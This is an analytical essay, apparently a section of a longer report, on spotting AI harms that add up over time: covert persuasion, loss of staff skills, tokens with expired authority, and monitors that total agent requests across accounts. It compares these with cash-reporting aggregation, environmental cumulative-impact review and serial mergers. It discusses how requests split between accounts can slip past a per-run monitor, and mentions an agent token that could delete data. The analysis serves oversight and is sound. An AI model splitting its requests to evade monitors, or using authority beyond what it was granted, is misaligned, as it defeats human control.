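Researchers have already used surveys and field experiments to measure AI's influence on opinion. The eight-week experiment on basic income was too small to show whether covert persuasion was slowly adding up. It measured an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. For an effect of that size to equal three standard errors, a study comparing only final answers would need about 15,600 people in each of two groups, roughly ten times the experiment's total. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number needed, but a year-long version would still be expensive. It would also need a comparison group, which becomes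 harder to find as more people use AI.

A repeated survey without a comparison group is cheaper. It can show that people's trust in a chatbot, or their ability to cope without it, has changed, but not whether the chatbot caused the change. It still gives an early warning, and researchers can then look for the cause with an experiment.

To help staff keep their skills, an organisation can have them do some of the work without AI. If a case takes one hour with AI and three hours without it, doing 5 of every 100 cases without AI raises the total from 100 hours to 110. The staff get practice, and their managers can compare the results with earlier ones. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' unaided performance after AI use, but they didn't test whether regular practice without AI prevents a loss of skill. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly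 manually more often because of a similar concern.

A company can also plant known faults and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did when it put dangerous commands into approval prompts. For code review, the company would have to remove every planted fault before release. It would also need to plant many faults, because a drop from 40 of 50 caught in one quarter to 35 of 50 in the next could easily be due to chance.

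Delegated authority can be set to expire unless someone renews it. If the access token at PocketOS had expired after 30 days, and the renewal form had listed its power to delete data, the token's owner might have noticed that power. Pandey and colleagues count the use of authority that nobody has revalidated as one class of violation, but they tested it only in small formal models. Periodic renewal could become as automatic as clicking "yes" on a prompt, but the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people may think more about larger, less frequent decisions.

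Outside audits have produced some useful results, such as METR's objections to Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage. But auditors can examine only what they are allowed to see, and a review of the company's argument doesn't measure what happens to its users.

### How US law adds up cash

Banking law has a well-developed version of the running total. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (August 2026 version) requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. The total covers all the bank's US branches. If a bank knows that one person deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches on the same day, it must therefore report the deposits, although none would require a report alone.

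Someone could still deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The two deposits are legal if the person made them separately only because they earned the money on different days.

Cash is easy to add up because it is counted in dollars and the rule sets a limit and a period. Deciding who counts as one person is harder. FinCEN, the Treasury office that runs the reporting system, issued guidance on businesses with a common owner after ruling on a person who used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. A monitor that adds up an agent's requests across several accounts would have the same problem.

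The system also collects far more reports than investigators read. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 56,000 a day. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the $10,000 threshold had not changed since 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 had it risen with inflation. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023 (regreport.info, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024).

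Investigators find the wider set of bank reports useful. The IRS, the US tax agency, says its criminal cases that used them had a 98% conviction rate from fiscal 2023 to 2025. This doesn't show that the reports caused the convictions, or that investigators needed all of them. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

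The worst failure came from treating a pattern as proof. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) summarises an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. In 91% of 278 sampled investigations where the auditors could determine the source of the money, the owners had obtained it legally. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations. Investigators usually seized the money because of the deposit pattern, before asking the owners about it. In 54 cases, the owners gave reasonable explanations, and in most of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked them. The IRS had already changed its policy in 2014 to pursue only illegally obtained money, except in unusual circumstances.

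### Cumulative effects and serial takeovers

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal decisions. Under rules issued in 1978, they had to include cumulative impacts, meaning a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. If 20 factories each add a little salt to a river, reviewers who look at one factory may find no problem. Scientists can measure the total by sampling the river water, even if they don't know which factory the salt came from.

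It was hard to decide which other projects to include and how far ahead to look. The Act also requires agencies only to study the effects, not to keep them below a limit, so an agency could find a large cumulative impact and still approve the project.

Much of the federal requirement is now gone. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality restored the definition of cumulative impacts after changes in 2020, then revoked its regulations in February 2025, according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The council made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The Interior Department dropped its own requirement the next month, in a rule that would speed up most project approvals, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

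The courts have also given agencies more freedom to leave effects out. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope of a review (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). The federal energy regulator cut back its cumulative reviews in June 2026, and its head cited a Supreme Court decision (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). *What's Left of NEPA?* (Farber, 2026) describes the law as dramatically weakened over three years. The Act remains, but officials were able to remove the duty to consider totals because it was in regulations. A similar duty for AI would last longer in a statute, although legislators could repeal that too.

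Merger policy has to deal with companies that buy many small rivals, one at a time. US regulators often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under their December 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves either a highly concentrated market or a company with more than 30% of the market.

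Suppose a market has 100 companies with 1% each. When a company with a share of *s*% buys a 1% company, the index rises by 2*s* points. One company can therefore buy 50 others and reach 51% of the market without any purchase raising the index by more than 100 points. Together, the 50 purchases raise the index from 100 to 2,650.

The 2023 guidelines address this by allowing regulators to examine a series of acquisitions together. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission kept them in force in February 2025, but guidelines don't bind the courts. The commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners in 2023, alleging that it had bought up anaesthesia practices in Texas and raised prices. In May 2024 a judge allowed the case against the company to continue but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had helped create the company.

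Takeovers leave dated records, and regulators can compare prices before and after them. But companies don't have to report most small deals in advance, so regulators may notice a series of them only after prices have risen. Undoing the series is also harder than blocking one purchase, because the acquired companies may no longer exist as separate businesses. For the same reason, an organisation that hands tasks to AI one at a time would do better to set a review point beforehand, such as when AI handles a quarter of the work.

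### The costs of watching more

Controls that compare many users could threaten their privacy and give more power to whoever holds the records. An AI company that links people's accounts to find requests split between them could learn much more about those people than it needs to. A government with access to the same system could use it to look for its critics.

For some harms, the company can avoid most of this by collecting totals or samples. A survey's precision depends mainly on how many people answer, not on the size of the population, so 10,000 volunteers can reveal a shift in a country of 5 million or 300 million. A company can also delete records after a fixed period, add noise to published totals and let an outside body inspect how it uses the system. These measures don't help much when the evidence depends on linking particular accounts. In those cases, it may be better to restrict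 bulk access to the data or accept that some split requests will get through.

An outside inspector also needs the right to see the records. The auditors who examined the cash seizures said investigators had significantly delayed the audit by labelling too much material as secret grand jury information.

Watching more activity also produces more false alarms. Suppose a service has a million runs a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.13% of the harmless ones raises about 1,390 alarms, of which 90 are correct. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful runs.

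False alarms matter less if an alarm only starts a second, more careful check, as in Claude Code's classifier. The cash seizures did so much damage because investigators acted on the first alarm and often didn't ask for an explanation. The company can also reduce false alarms by choosing a few measures in advance instead of searching thousands for anything unusual. If it tests 1,000 unrelated measures at three standard errors, it should expect about one false alarm.

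Pandey and colleagues instead question whether monitors matter as much as the model's own behaviour. Some of the agents they tested behaved well without a monitor. A company with a limited budget might therefore prevent more harm by training a better model than by building more monitors.

Good behaviour matters, especially for leaks that a monitor of single runs can't detect. But the company needs tests to know whether its model behaves well, and the next version may behave differently. Pandey and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend more audits and comparisons between runs. A better-behaved model also wouldn't fix a process like the insurer's, where every component did its job, or maintain the skills of staff who rarely work without AI.
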